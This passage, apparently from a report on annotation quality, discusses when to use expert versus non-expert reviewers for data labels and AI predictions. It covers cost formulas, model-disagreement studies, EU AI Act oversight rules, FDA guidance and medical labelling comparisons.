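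The defects must also be independent of one another and typical of real work. Three hundred photographs of the same ten cracks provide about as much evidence as ten cases, not 300. The pilot should also spread the cases over several operators, because one operator's perfect score is weak evidence of how well others will do.

Many projects compare far fewer cases than this. *Is Clinical Text Enough?* (2026) had a cardiology expert and a non-expert annotate the same ten clinical notes to measure their consistency. Each note contains many terms, so the comparison can reveal a serious misunderstanding. But even if their annotations had matched on all ten notes, the two people could still differ on about a quarter of notes in general.

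### Experts and trained operators on satellite images

One of the largest comparisons of this kind comes from mapping. In *Dynamic World, Near real-time global 10 m land use land cover mapping*, Brown, Brumby and colleagues (2022) built a model that uses satellite images to label land as water, trees, grass and so on. Twenty-five people experienced in interpreting such images labelled about 4,000 square image tiles. The team used these tiles to train and test 45 "non-experts", who then labelled about 20,000 more. Because of this preparation, the 45 were trained operators rather than lay operators.

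For the comparison, three experts and one non-expert each labelled the same 409 tiles. They drew outlines around areas of land and could leave parts of a tile blank, so some pixels had labels from all three experts and others from only one. How often the non-experts agreed with the experts depended on which pixels counted:

| Pixels that count | Non-experts' agreement with the experts |
|---|---|
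| All three experts gave a label and agreed | 91.5% |
| At least two experts agreed | 81.4% |
| No two experts disagreed, but one or two may have left the pixel blank | 77.8% |
| At least two experts agreed, or only one gave a label | 75.2% |

The first figure is highest because it leaves out every pixel that divided the experts or made one of them hesitate. When Brown and colleagues tested their model under the same rules, the strictest rule kept about 28 million pixels, while the third kept 68 million. A project that reported only the 91.5% would be showing how its operators perform on land that is easy to label. The looser rules also have a weakness, since the "expert" answer for some pixels is one person's opinion. Some of the gap between 77.8% and 100% would remain even if a single expert replaced the operators, because that expert would sometimes disagree with the others.

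The results by class are more useful for choosing a reviewer. Under the third rule, the non-experts agreed with the experts on 92.6% of the pixels the experts labeled as water, 92.0% of those they labeled as built area and 87.3% of those they labeled as trees. They agreed on only 48.1% for flooded vegetation, 30.9% for bare ground and 22.4% for grass.

Something besides lack of knowledge probably contributed to the disagreement over grass. By the published rates, the non-experts used the "shrub and scrub" label about 1.6 times as often as the experts, and "grass" less than half as often, so the two groups seem to have drawn the line in different places. The written definitions allowed this, because "grass" included open savanna with few or no trees, and "shrub and scrub" included savanna with very sparse grasses, trees or other plants. The model also did poorly on grass, finding 33.8% of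 it under the third rule but 60.6% where all three experts had agreed. Rewriting those two definitions and repeating the comparison would be worthwhile before paying experts to label grassland.

For training, Brown and colleagues kept both groups' labels, treating an expert's as about 82% certain and a non-expert's as about 73%.

### Disagreement among language models as a cheap sign

Pilots take expert time, so researchers have looked for ways to find difficult cases with less help from experts. One is to give the same cases to several language models and see where their answers differ.

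Nakamura and colleagues tested this on tasks from 14 published political science studies. For each study, 13 models and the three authors independently applied the same written rules to 100 texts, giving each a yes-or-no label. If *p* is the share of models that answer yes, 2*p*(1 − *p*) measures their disagreement. It is 0 when all the models agree, 0.26 when they split 11 to 2, and 0.5 when they split evenly. In the seven studies where the three authors agreed more, the models' disagreement averaged 0.075 on texts that all three labeled the same way and 0.250 on texts that divided them. In the other seven studies, the averages were 0.085 and 0.239. Paid online workers also disagreed more on the texts that split the models.

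The three authors are PhD students in political science who, by design, did not train or practice on these tasks. The study therefore shows that models disagree where educated generalists do, which is a weaker finding than if they disagreed where experienced specialists do.

*Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used disagreement between models to decide which cases experts should look at. Six models labelled the teaching strategy in 6,595 remarks from tutoring transcripts. Experts then labelled some of the remarks on which the models disagreed and explained their reasons, and a language model used these explanations to rewrite the labelling guideline. Models that followed the new guideline matched the experts' labels 64.9% of the time, compared with 57.8% for a guideline that two experts had refined over six months. Both figures are too low for unsupervised labelling,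 but the new guideline did better after only a few hours of expert work on the disputed cases.

Disagreement is therefore a good way to find cases for a pilot and gaps in the instructions. Agreement is much weaker evidence that a case is easy, because models often make the same mistake. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but the correct answer often lost the vote.

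*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that models share more of their errors when they are individually accurate or come from the same developer. If that pattern holds, disagreement between models will reveal a smaller share of the remaining mistakes as models improve. He and colleagues sensibly chose models from different companies to get more varied answers, but this may not be enough.

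Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, show why. Suppose one model accepts 10% of false claims and another accepts 5%. If their errors are independent, both accept the same 0.5% of false claims. If the first model accepts every false claim that the second accepts, both accept the same 5%, ten times as many, though neither model is less accurate. The researchers compared pairs of models using two methods of reading each model's verdict from its internal activity. With one method, pairing models from different families instead of the same family lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With the other method, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

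Asking models the opposite question as well catches some of their shared mistakes without an expert. A model that marks both "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72" as true must be wrong once. In a worked example from Gorbett and colleagues, two models both mark the false statement as true in 10 of 100 such pairs. In 6 of those 10, they also both mark the true statement as true, which exposes the error. In the other 4, their answers are consistent but wrong, so this check can't distinguish them from correct ones.

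All these studies used text, so we don't know how far the results carry over to X-rays or photographs of welds. In any field, experts should also check a random sample of the cases on which the models agree. If they find no defects in 300 products that every model labelled "no defect", up to 1% of such products could still be defective by the rule of three. If only 1% of all products are defective, the models could therefore have missed nearly all the defects. Measuring the miss rate requires a separate set of products known to be defective.

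## Choosing the reviewer by comparing expected costs

Once a project team has rated the harm of a wrong label and run a pilot to find out how often each kind of reviewer errs, it can work out the expected cost per case for each kind, including the cost of mistakes, and choose the one with the lowest expected cost.

That cost has three parts. The project always pays the reviewer's fee. If the case has a real problem, the reviewer may miss it. If the case has no problem, the reviewer may raise a false alarm. Averaged over many cases, the cost per case is

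$$C = f + p\,m\,H_{\text{miss}} + (1-p)\,a\,H_{\text{alarm}}$$

where *f* is the fee, *p* the prevalence, *m* the reviewer's miss rate and *a* the false-alarm rate. The two *H* terms are the harm, in money, of one miss and one false alarm. Prevalence multiplies the miss rate because a miss needs both a real problem and a reviewer who overlooks it.

Subtracting the expert's cost from the operator's shows when the expert is the better choice:

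$$f_E - f_O < p\,(m_O - m_E)\,H_{\text{miss}} + (1-p)\,(a_O - a_E)\,H_{\text{alarm}}$$

The left side is the extra fee, and the right side is the harm that the expert avoids. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) uses the same rule for a program that can either rely on its own forecast or buy an expert's. Buying is worthwhile when the expected reduction in loss exceeds the fee.

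The formula represents severity as the harm from a mistake and difficulty as the gap between the two reviewers' error rates. It multiplies the two, so the right side is zero if mistakes do no harm or if operators and experts make equally many of them. In either case, the expert isn't worth a higher fee, however large the other factor is.

The formula works best for live predictions, since each wrong answer leads directly to a decision. The harm from a wrong training or test label includes every later decision that goes wrong because of it, which is much harder to estimate.

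### An invented example

In this invented example, a company checks metal parts for cracks. Two percent of the parts are cracked, and each false alarm costs $20 because someone has to retest a sound part.

| | Operator | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Fee per part | $0.50 | $8.00 |
| Miss rate | 15% | 5% |
| False-alarm rate | 5% | 3% |

If *H* is the harm of a missed crack, the costs per part are

$$C_O = 0.50 + 0.02 \times 0.15 \times H + 0.98 \times 0.05 \times 20 = 1.48 + 0.003H$$

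$$C_E = 8.00 + 0.02 \times 0.05 \times H + 0.98 \times 0.03 \times 20 \approx 8.59 + 0.001H$$

The operator's and the expert's total costs per part are equal when *H*, the cost of a missed crack, is about $3,550. If a missed crack costs $500, the operator's total is $2.98 and the expert's is $9.09. If it costs $50,000, the operator's total is about $151 and the expert's is about $59.

Now suppose the cracks are easy to see, so that the operator misses only 6% of them and raises false alarms on 3% of sound parts. The expert then prevents one miss in every 5,000 parts, compared with one in every 500 for the difficult cracks. Preventing one miss therefore requires 5,000 extra fees of $7.50, which raises the break-even harm to $37,500.

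Other changes to the difficult case also move the break-even point, and prevalence has an especially large effect:

| Change to the example | Break-even harm of a miss |
|---|---|
| None | $3,550 |
| Expert's fee is $16 | $7,550 |
| Prevalence is 0.2% | $35,500 |
| Prevalence is 20% | $360 |

Prevalence is the share of real problems among the cases the reviewer sees. It can be very high if the reviewer sees only cases that a model has flagged. About 74% of the scans that the Würzburg model flagged showed bleeding. At that prevalence, the break-even harm in the invented example would be only about $100 if the reviewers' error rates stayed the same. Those rates might change, because flagged cases are an unusual selection and reviewers who know a case was flagged may examine it differently.

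Reducing false alarms can also justify hiring an expert. In the difficult case, the expert raises about two fewer false alarms per 100 parts. If each false alarm cost more than about $383, the expert would be worth the fee even if missed cracks did no harm.

### What counts as the fee

The fee should be the price of a usable label, which can be well above the advertised price. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), people decided whether the word "they" referred to one person or to several. Online workers cost $40.98 per 100 examples, but the researchers had to discard the work of 23 of the 41 workers, which raised the cost to $93.33 per 100 usable examples. Local students cost less, at $68.75, and were more accurate than the online workers who described themselves as experts in English.

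A project that loses money while it waits should also add that loss to the slower reviewer's fee. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) compared people who labelled opinions in text. Online workers finished each study within two days, at about £0.41 for three labels on the same example. Students worked for course credits and took several weeks.

Some errors cost less than their raw rates suggest because a project can correct them. Montreuil and colleagues give the example of a weather model that follows daily changes well but always forecasts too high. Subtracting the usual excess makes its forecasts useful. In their tests, a method that learned such corrections had lower total costs than seven methods that used the purchased answers unchanged. An operator who always measures cracks a millimetre too long could be good value for the same reason. Correction works for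 measurements and scores, but much less well for a plain "crack" or "no crack", because the label alone doesn't show which answers are wrong.

### Three operators instead of one expert

Operators are cheap enough for a project to have several of them label the same case and take the majority answer. In the example, three operators cost $1.50 per part. Their vote misses a crack when at least two of them miss it. If their errors are independent, meaning that one operator's miss makes another's no more likely, the chance of this is

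$$3 \times 0.15^2 \times 0.85 + 0.15^3 \approx 0.061$$

The miss rate therefore falls from 15% to about 6%, close to the expert's 5%, and the false-alarm rate falls from 5% to 0.7%. The vote is cheaper than a single operator if a missed crack costs more than about $90, and cheaper than the expert if it costs less than about $32,300.

Most of that advantage disappears if operators make the same mistakes. Suppose that one crack in ten is of a kind no operator has learned to recognise, so all three miss it. Their other misses are lapses of attention, which bring each operator's miss rate up to the same 15% as before. The vote removes most of the lapses but none of the shared mistakes, so it misses 10.8% of cracks. With the false-alarm rate unchanged, the expert becomes the better choice at a harm of about $6,000. Hiring more operators wouldn't help much, because the miss rate can't fall below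 10%.

Assuming independence can badly mislead the company if it counts the votes differently. Suppose it treats a part as cracked if even one of the three operators flags it. With the shared blind spot, this rule misses just over 10% of cracks, whereas independent operators would miss only 0.3%. Independent operators would raise false alarms on 14% of sound parts, but at $20 each these are affordable, and the three operators would cost less than the expert however much harm a miss did. A company that assumed independence would therefore replace the inspector with three people who know nothing about metal, even on the most dangerous parts.

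How much operators' errors overlap depends on the task. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), paid German speakers labelled TikTok material for a study of hate speech, and a domain expert relabelled 120 items without seeing their labels. The expert agreed with the majority on 88.3% of the items, and on 96.3% of those where the annotators were unanimous. The expert also agreed with individual annotators more than the annotators agreed with one another (average kappa 0.65 against 0.47). This suggests much of the annotators' disagreement was individual error, which a vote can remove. But fluent speakers already have much of the knowledge this task requires, so it is a favourable case for voting.

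When people searched aerial photographs for solar panels, teams of three didn't find significantly more panels than individuals did. If everyone overlooks the same faint panels, a team will overlook them too.

A pilot can test whether operators tend to miss the same defects. If three operators each miss 15% of defects independently, all three should miss the same one only about once in 300. If all three miss the same ten defects out of 100, their errors are not independent. The project should then calculate the vote's error rates from the votes themselves, because estimates based on the individual rates will be far too low.

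### A two-by-two table

A project can often make a first decision without exact figures by asking only whether a mistake would be costly and whether operators do much worse than experts.

| | Operators do nearly as well as experts | Operators do much worse than experts |
|---|---|---|
| A mistake costs little | One operator | One operator, with better training or instructions if these are cheap |
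| A mistake costs a lot | Several operators who work separately | An expert, or several if experts also make many mistakes |

The lower-left cell favors a vote among operators, even though the example put a single expert ahead of a single operator once a missed easy crack cost more than $37,500. Errors on easy data are more likely to be lapses, which voting is good at removing. Experts get tired too, and their qualifications don't prevent the lapses that follow. If each operator misses 6% of cracks independently, a vote of three misses about 1%, compared with 5% for the expert, and costs $1.50 instead of $8.

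Professionals may find the upper-right cell the hardest to accept. It means leaving known mistakes in place because preventing them would cost more than the mistakes do. In the example, an operator who misses 15% of the cracks is still the right choice if each missed crack costs $500.

The table is misleading when a label is difficult for everyone. If operators and experts both miss 40% of cracks because the photographs are blurred, the gap between their error rates is zero, so the label goes in the left-hand column with the easy ones. The company is right not to pay for an expert, but it needs better photographs and shouldn't assume that an operator's check makes the parts safe.

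How much a missed crack must cost to justify the expert also depends on prevalence. With the same two reviewers and the same fees, the cut-off was $35,500 at a prevalence of 0.2% but only $360 at 20%. A company that adopts another company's cut-off when its own prevalence is different may therefore be wrong by a factor of about a hundred.

Finally, one label can belong in two cells. Operators might match the expert on wide cracks but do much worse on hairline ones, and the average gap between operators and the expert would then be inaccurate for both kinds. If someone can tell the two kinds apart before the review, the project can choose a reviewer for each kind or even for each case.

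### Harms that resist pricing

A project can often use the formula without putting a price on a death or a lost limb, which many people would refuse to do. It can calculate the break-even harm first and then ask only whether a miss is worse than that. In the example, the break-even harm is $3,550, and a life is clearly worth more.

The difficulty returns when the break-even point is high or when the harm is a small chance of a severe outcome. Health economists then often measure health in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), each equal to a year of life in full health. *Results from a Swedish model-based analysis of the cost-effectiveness* compares ways of reading mammograms, the X-rays used in breast screening. In its main scenario, an AI system scored each image for risk, and two radiologists read those with intermediate or elevated scores. In another, the system handled the lower-risk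 images alone and one radiologist read the rest. The second approach saved the most on screening, €29,376, but reduced the health gain from 10.8 QALYs to 5.2.

Whether such a saving is worthwhile depends on the price of a QALY, which somebody still has to choose. Suppose each miss takes a tenth of a QALY from a patient on average, and the fees and error rates are those of the invented example. A health service that values a QALY at $30,000 would put the harm per miss at $3,000 and choose the operator. At $50,000 per QALY, the harm would be $5,000 and it would choose the expert.

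Published analyses show the trade-offs in this choice but don't settle it. *Cost Effectiveness Analysis of an AI-Assisted Breast Cancer Screening Programme in Singapore* estimates that screening by AI alone would reduce missed cancers from 144 to 85, while producing 4,097 false alarms and raising total costs by 1.35 million Singapore dollars, or about 18,700 Singapore dollars for each additional quality-adjusted life year (QALY). A reader who thinks a QALY is worth less than that can reject the plan without disputing any of the study's medical assumptions.

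When a catastrophe is too rare to measure, its average cost is little more than a guess, so a project does better to rely on the harm class.

### Uncertain error rates

The formula gives an exact answer even when its inputs are made up. Measured error rates are also uncertain. If the operator's 15% miss rate came from a pilot with 100 cracks, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 23%. Even if every other number were exact, the break-even harm could then be anywhere from about $2,000 to $8,900.

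If a missed crack costs $200 or $100,000, the choice of reviewer is the same across the whole range, so a bigger pilot would waste money. If it costs $4,000, the evidence doesn't favour either reviewer. The company could then test more cracked parts, or it could choose whichever reviewer is easier to use, since the expected costs are similar.

Pure guesses are riskier because they have no margin of error to check. For instance, a miss rate supplied by the operators' manager may be too low. A company that hasn't run a pilot study should at least repeat the calculation with the highest miss rate it finds plausible.

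### Scarce experts

The formula assumes that anyone who pays the fee can get an expert, but there may be no expert to hire. In *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026), seven of the labelling-project managers interviewed said that limits on cost and time kept them from using experts regularly, although they regarded expert labels as the gold standard. *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* reports that most organised breast-screening programmes in Europe have two radiologists read every mammogram, despite a worldwide shortage of radiologists.

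When experts are scarce, the other work they give up to check labels can be worth far more than their fee. Suppose the metal company has two production lines with the same prevalence and error rates, but a missed crack costs $5,000 on the first line and $50,000 on the second. Using the expert saves about $3 per part on the first line and $93 per part on the second. If the expert can't check every part, they should prioritize the second line and leave the first to operators.

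A team can rank its jobs by the saving per hour of expert time and give them to experts in that order until the hours run out. This is a sensible rule of thumb, but *From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations* (2026) cautions that choosing by the ratio of benefit to cost isn't always the best plan over several steps. For example, a large job at the top of the list may use up hours that would have saved more if spent on two smaller jobs.

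### Harm to people who don't pay for the check

A company that chooses its reviewer by this formula will tend to count only its own losses. Suppose a missed crack does $20,000 of harm, and the company bears a tenth of it while its customers bear the rest. The company would enter $2,000, which is below the break-even point of $3,550, and choose the operator. If it also counted its customers' losses, it would enter $20,000, and the expert would clearly be the better choice.

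The comparison should include all the harm a wrong label causes, whoever suffers it. A company has little financial reason to include it all unless customers can sue the company or refuse to buy from it, or a law protects them by setting a minimum standard of checking.

### Legal minimums in the EU

Where a law sets a minimum standard for reviewers, the cost comparison can only choose among those who meet it. The European Union's AI Act sets two relevant minimums for systems it classes as high-risk. These include certain uses in recruitment, education and law enforcement, and some AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Both minimums concern people who oversee a system in use, so they affect who checks live predictions but not who labels training data.

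Under the wider rule in paragraph 2 of the European Commission's *Article 26* page, an organisation that uses a high-risk system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the necessary support. The Act doesn't require a specific qualification, and the next paragraph leaves organisations free to arrange their own staff, so a trained operator could be enough for a label that trained operators can judge. An operator who couldn't recognise a wrong answer would lack the competence, and one who wasn't allowed to overrule the system would lack the authority.

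Adding a reviewer doesn't free a system from these duties. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard's summary of the Commission's draft guidelines, human involvement doesn't by itself take a system out of the high-risk class, because it doesn't change what the system is for.

Paragraph 5 of the European Commission's *Article 14* page sets the stricter rule for remote biometric identification, in which a system recognises people by their faces, voices or other bodily features without their active involvement. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. One example of remote identification on the Commission's *Biometrics* page is comparing faces in stadium camera footage with a database after an incident. Unlocking a phone with a face doesn't count, nor does a check at a stadium entrance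 where visitors step in front of the camera.

Police, migration, border and asylum authorities may be exempt from double verification if EU or national law considers it disproportionate. This exception is wide, since a false match can do some of its worst harm when these authorities act on it. They must still follow the competence rule in Article 26, which has no such exception.

The Act's preamble, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, makes the double check fairly easy to organise. The two people may work for the same organisation, one of them may be the system's operator, and it can be enough for the system's logs to record their separate checks. As with the operators' vote, the second person helps more when the two people's errors are more independent. If each person wrongly confirms 5% of false matches independently, both will confirm only 0.25% of them. If the same strong resemblance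 fools them both, they could both confirm as many as 5%.

Neither rule applies yet. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the duties for high-risk systems without changing the wording of these two rules. The new dates depend on why a system is high-risk:

| Kind of high-risk system | Rules that will apply | Start date |
|---|---|---|
| Remote biometric identification | Competence and double verification | 2 December 2027 |
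| Other listed uses, such as recruitment and education | Competence | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices | Competence | 2 August 2028 |

The rules apply to systems on the market before the relevant date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Suppliers and users of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 either way.

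The amendment also narrows the rules for factories. AI that a company uses only for quality control unrelated to safety no longer counts as a safety component, which is one way a system can become high-risk. This exclusion would normally cover a model that looks for scratches on phone cases, but it doesn't cover a system whose failure would endanger health or safety.

AI in machinery moves to separate machinery rules, which the Commission must bring into line with much of the AI Act by 2 August 2028. The amendment's preamble lists the provisions these rules must reflect. It includes the part of the Act that contains Article 14 but omits Article 26, so the duty to assign competent overseers may not carry over in the same form.

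The position of medical devices under the AI Act could still change, so a hospital planning its reviewers for 2028 can't yet be sure which law will set the minimum. The law firm Morgan Lewis (2026) notes that medical devices, unlike machinery, stayed within the Act's main rules. But a Commission proposal from December 2025 would make the EU's device laws the primary framework for medical AI, according to another firm, Taylor Wessing. The European Parliament's health committee voted on the reform of those laws on 3 December 2026. The same day, the TÜV-Verband, an association of German inspection bodies, warned that exemptions from the AI Act could create new risks for patients. Its members earn money from inspections, so it has an interest in strict rules.

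## How medicine sets the reviewer's level

The EU's AI Act sets minimum requirements for the people who oversee a high-risk system in use. In its general advice, the US medical device regulator also expects manufacturers to describe the people who labelled the data and show how well those reviewers agreed with each other, but it doesn't tell manufacturers whom to choose.

### What the FDA asks about labels

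By June 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised about 1,450 devices that use AI, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). Most are for radiology, cardiology and neurology. In *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), a draft dated 7 January, the FDA advises companies that apply for authorisation, including on the labels in their training and test data.

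If clinicians' judgements make up the reference standard, the FDA asks the company to report:

- how many clinicians took part, and their qualifications
- the grading protocol they followed and the information they had in front of them
- the blinding, meaning what the company kept from them so that it couldn't sway their answers
- how the company combined their answers and settled disagreements
- how much they differed from one another, or from their own earlier answers, and whether that much variation is normal for the task

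The company should also say how uncertain the standard is and what it did with cases that had no clear answer.

The FDA asks similar questions about annotators, the people who mark up the data, but doesn't assume that they are clinicians. It asks about their expertise, their training and instructions, how the company checked their work, and how it will deal with wrong labels. It recommends that annotators work without seeing one another's decisions, because otherwise their agreement might only show that one copied another.

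None of these questions requires a minimum level of expertise. A company may use one radiologist or a panel of five, and its annotators may be students, as long as it can defend the choice. This flexibility makes sense because labeling tasks vary so much in difficulty. Requiring specialists for every task would waste their time on easy outlines, but requiring only a doctor of any specialty would be too weak a standard for labeling a faint bleed.

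A company may not find out that its reviewers were inadequate until the FDA examines the application, when relabelling would be slow and expensive. This is one reason the FDA encourages companies to discuss their plans early. Its guidance for some kinds of device also specifies the reference standard to use.

The advice was still a draft in the autumn of 2026. The FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* put it on the B-list, for documents the agency would publish if it had the resources. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reported on 2 October that finishing it had become a top priority for the following twelve months. Even the final version will be a recommendation, not a legal requirement.

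### When a clinician can check the software's advice

Another FDA document, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), deals with checks on live predictions. Under a US law passed in 2016, software that advises health professionals doesn't count as a medical device if it meets four conditions. The document is the FDA's final guidance on those conditions.

A human check can help keep software outside the device rules. One condition for staying outside them is that a health professional can independently review the basis for a recommendation and so doesn't have to rely mainly on the software.

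The FDA (2026) issued the current version on 29 January. It recommends that developers explain in plain language what the software is for, what information it uses, and how they built and tested it. The software should also show the professional any relevant facts about the individual patient, including missing or unexpected data. Even an experienced doctor could not check the recommendation without this information.

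The professional also needs time. The FDA says that software for critical, urgent decisions fails the condition, because the user probably won't have time to review the basis for its advice. The agency is concerned about automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system's suggestions. A doctor might follow wrong advice, or might fail to act because the software gave no warning.

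For example, the FDA doesn't intend to enforce the device rules on software that estimates a patient's risk of future heart trouble from facts such as weight, smoking and blood pressure. It does intend to regulate the same software if it predicts the risk for the next 24 hours. The same cardiologist could use the software in both cases, so the difference here is the time available, not the reviewer's qualification.

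Two law firms have pointed out weaknesses in this part of the guidance. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the FDA still hasn't explained when a decision counts as time-critical. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) objects that the agency supports its concern about automation bias with a single 2004 article, published by an aeronautics institute. Cooley advises companies that the guidance affects.

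Software that analyses medical images can't be exempt, whoever reviews its output, because it fails another of the four conditions. A model that looks for bleeding on head scans is therefore a device even if a neuroradiologist checks every result. Software that only drafts a summary of a radiologist's written findings may be exempt. Software that gives recommendations to patients or carers is also a device, and having a lay user check them doesn't change that.

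The FDA hasn't yet written guidance for devices that use generative AI, the kind that produces new text or images. In August, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper and asked for comments on how to assess the risk of these devices. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) describes a proposed framework that would classify devices by how independently they act and how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be. The framework is close to the IMDRF grid, but it doesn't measure how hard the output is to check, so a manufacturer would still need evidence about its reviewers.

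### Specialists' labels for brain scans

Some of that evidence comes from Benger, Wood and colleagues (2023), in *Factors affecting the labelling accuracy of brain MRI studies*. They wanted to train a model to label the reports that neuroradiologists at a London hospital had written on brain MRI scans, so that researchers could use those labels to train other models on the scans.

Neuroradiologists labelled 5,000 reports for the project. For 3,000, two specialists independently decided whether the report described a normal or abnormal brain. They agreed on 94.9%, and a third specialist helped settle the rest. For the other 2,000, three specialists looked for 12 kinds of abnormality, such as bleeding, tumours and recent strokes. All three agreed in 95.3% of cases.

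A neurologist with ten years' clinical experience involving brain MRI and a junior radiologist with three years of general radiology training also labelled reports. Both prepared for six months, with team meetings every two weeks to discuss the categories and borderline cases. The researchers then trained each model on one person's labels and tested it against the neuroradiologists' consensus.

They scored the models with F1, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of a model's flags that are right, and recall is another name for sensitivity.

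$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

For example, 294 of the Würzburg model's 395 flags were correct (74.4% precision), and it found 93.6% of the bleeds, so its F1 was 0.83. F1 ignores correct negatives, so a model can't score well just because most scans are normal, as it can with overall accuracy.

In distinguishing normal from abnormal, the model trained on a neuroradiologist's labels had an F1 of 0.90, and the one trained on the neurologist's labels had an F1 of 0.76. The paper's chart compares the two with sensitivity fixed at 90%. If the F1 scores come from that setting, precision was 90% for the first model and about 66% for the second, which means a tenth of the first model's flags were false, compared with about a third of the second's.

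The neurologist's result was poor enough that Benger and colleagues didn't try a non-radiologist on the 12 categories. The junior radiologist did label them, and the resulting model had an F1 of 0.71, a drop from what specialist labels achieved. (The 0.90 is not the right comparison, because it belongs to the easier question.)

This task depended on knowing how radiologists write, and a neurologist can be an expert on the brain without knowing that. One report might mention "microhaemorrhages", while another describes the same tiny bleeds as signal loss from haemosiderin, an iron deposit that old blood leaves behind. No short set of instructions could list every such phrase, and Benger and colleagues suggest that people outside the specialty may misread the haemosiderin version.

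The comparison has only one labeller of each type, so the gap might partly reflect the individuals. Benger and colleagues reply that even if other non-specialists did well, knowing that a few did badly would rule out using them routinely. That conclusion goes too far, because a project can test each labeller and keep those who pass, as the satellite-mapping team did with its operators.

Specialist labellers also couldn't recover what the reports left out. Neuroradiologists checked the images for 500 of the scans and found that labels from the reports had caught 98.7% of the abnormal scans but only 69.2% of those with bleeding. The specialists who wrote the reports had sometimes left out findings that didn't matter to the patient's doctor, such as one or two tiny bleeds in an ageing brain. A project that needs to label every bleed therefore needs someone to look at the images.

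### Where experience helps on a chest X-ray

Two years later, *Impact of Radiologist Experience on AI Annotation Quality in Chest Radiographs* (Multusch, Hansen and colleagues, 2025) compared more people and used images. Fifteen readers outlined structures on 53 chest X-rays from intensive care. Five were medical students who had practised on fifty X-rays, five were junior radiologists with one to four years of experience, and five were senior radiologists with more than five. Three other radiologists, each with over ten years' experience, set the reference outlines by consensus.

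The Dice coefficient measures how well two outlines match. It is twice the area they share divided by the sum of their areas, so it runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. These are the average scores:

| Structure | Medical students | Junior radiologists | Senior radiologists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left lung | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Heart | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Superior vena cava (a large vein above the heart) | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
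| Cloudy area from pneumonia | 0.52 | 0.62 | 0.63 |

Senior radiologists were barely better than students at outlining the heart on X-rays, but far better at outlining the vena cava, a vein whose edges are so hard to see that a reader has to know where they should be. Junior radiologists outlined pneumonia clearly better than students, but seniors did hardly any better than juniors. Even the seniors' scores for pneumonia were low, probably because of the limits of X-rays.

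Experience did not guarantee good work. The most experienced of the fifteen readers was only average on most structures. One junior radiologist ignored the instructions for outlining the lung and did far worse than the others, which helps explain why the juniors scored below the students on that structure.

Readers also traced a central venous catheter, a thin tube that runs into a large vein. The students' median error against the reference tracing was 2.3 mm, close to the seniors' 1.7 mm, but students were more than 30 mm out in 18% of cases, compared with 4% for seniors. Many of the patients had other tubes that a reader could confuse with the catheter, and identifying the right one takes more learning than tracing it.

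All the readers knew that every patient had pneumonia, so the results don't show how well students would detect it. Multusch and colleagues also didn't train models on the outlines. Models tolerate some random error in training labels, so the students' outlines might do less harm than these scores suggest. As in the brain MRI comparison, specialists set the reference, and some of the seniors' advantage may come from habits they share with those specialists.

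### Tubes and eye photographs

People without medical training can do well at judging whether a chest X-ray shows a tube at all. Two such people labelled thousands of chest X-rays for *Augmenting Chest X-ray Datasets with Non-Expert Annotations* (Cheplygina, Damgaard and colleagues, 2023). The project focused on tubes because they can mislead a model. A chest drain treats a collapsed lung, so a model might learn to recognise the drain instead of the disease.

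The two annotators, who also co-wrote the paper, first studied guidelines and medical tutorials. They then independently reviewed 3,709 images, marking how certain they were that each showed a drain. Keeping only the labels both were certain about left 3,543 images.

The team trained a drain detector on these labels and measured its performance by AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher score to a random image with a drain than to a random image without one. Guessing gives 50%. The best detector scored 92.1% against lay labels and 89.6% against a radiologist's labels that the team had held back for the final test, so it had learned to find drains and not just to copy the two lay labelers' mistakes.

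On a second collection of X-rays, agreement between the lay annotators and the published labels varied by type of tube. Cohen's kappa was 0.91 for tracheostomy tubes, which enter through the neck, and 0.72 for chest drains. Agreement was only moderate for feeding tubes and for breathing tubes that pass down the throat. A program had extracted most of the published labels from the written reports, so the lay annotators weren't necessarily wrong when they disagreed with a label.

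Diagnosis was much less consistent, even among experts. Several teams had already labelled diseases in the first collection, and Cheplygina and colleagues found little or no agreement between the teams' labels for pneumonia. They point out that diagnosing pneumonia usually requires clinical information that an X-ray doesn't contain.

The two annotators had put so much effort into learning the task that they were closer to trained operators than lay ones. Cheplygina and colleagues warn that the result may not apply to online workers who switch between many kinds of job. They also say nobody should use non-expert labels to claim that one algorithm is better than another.

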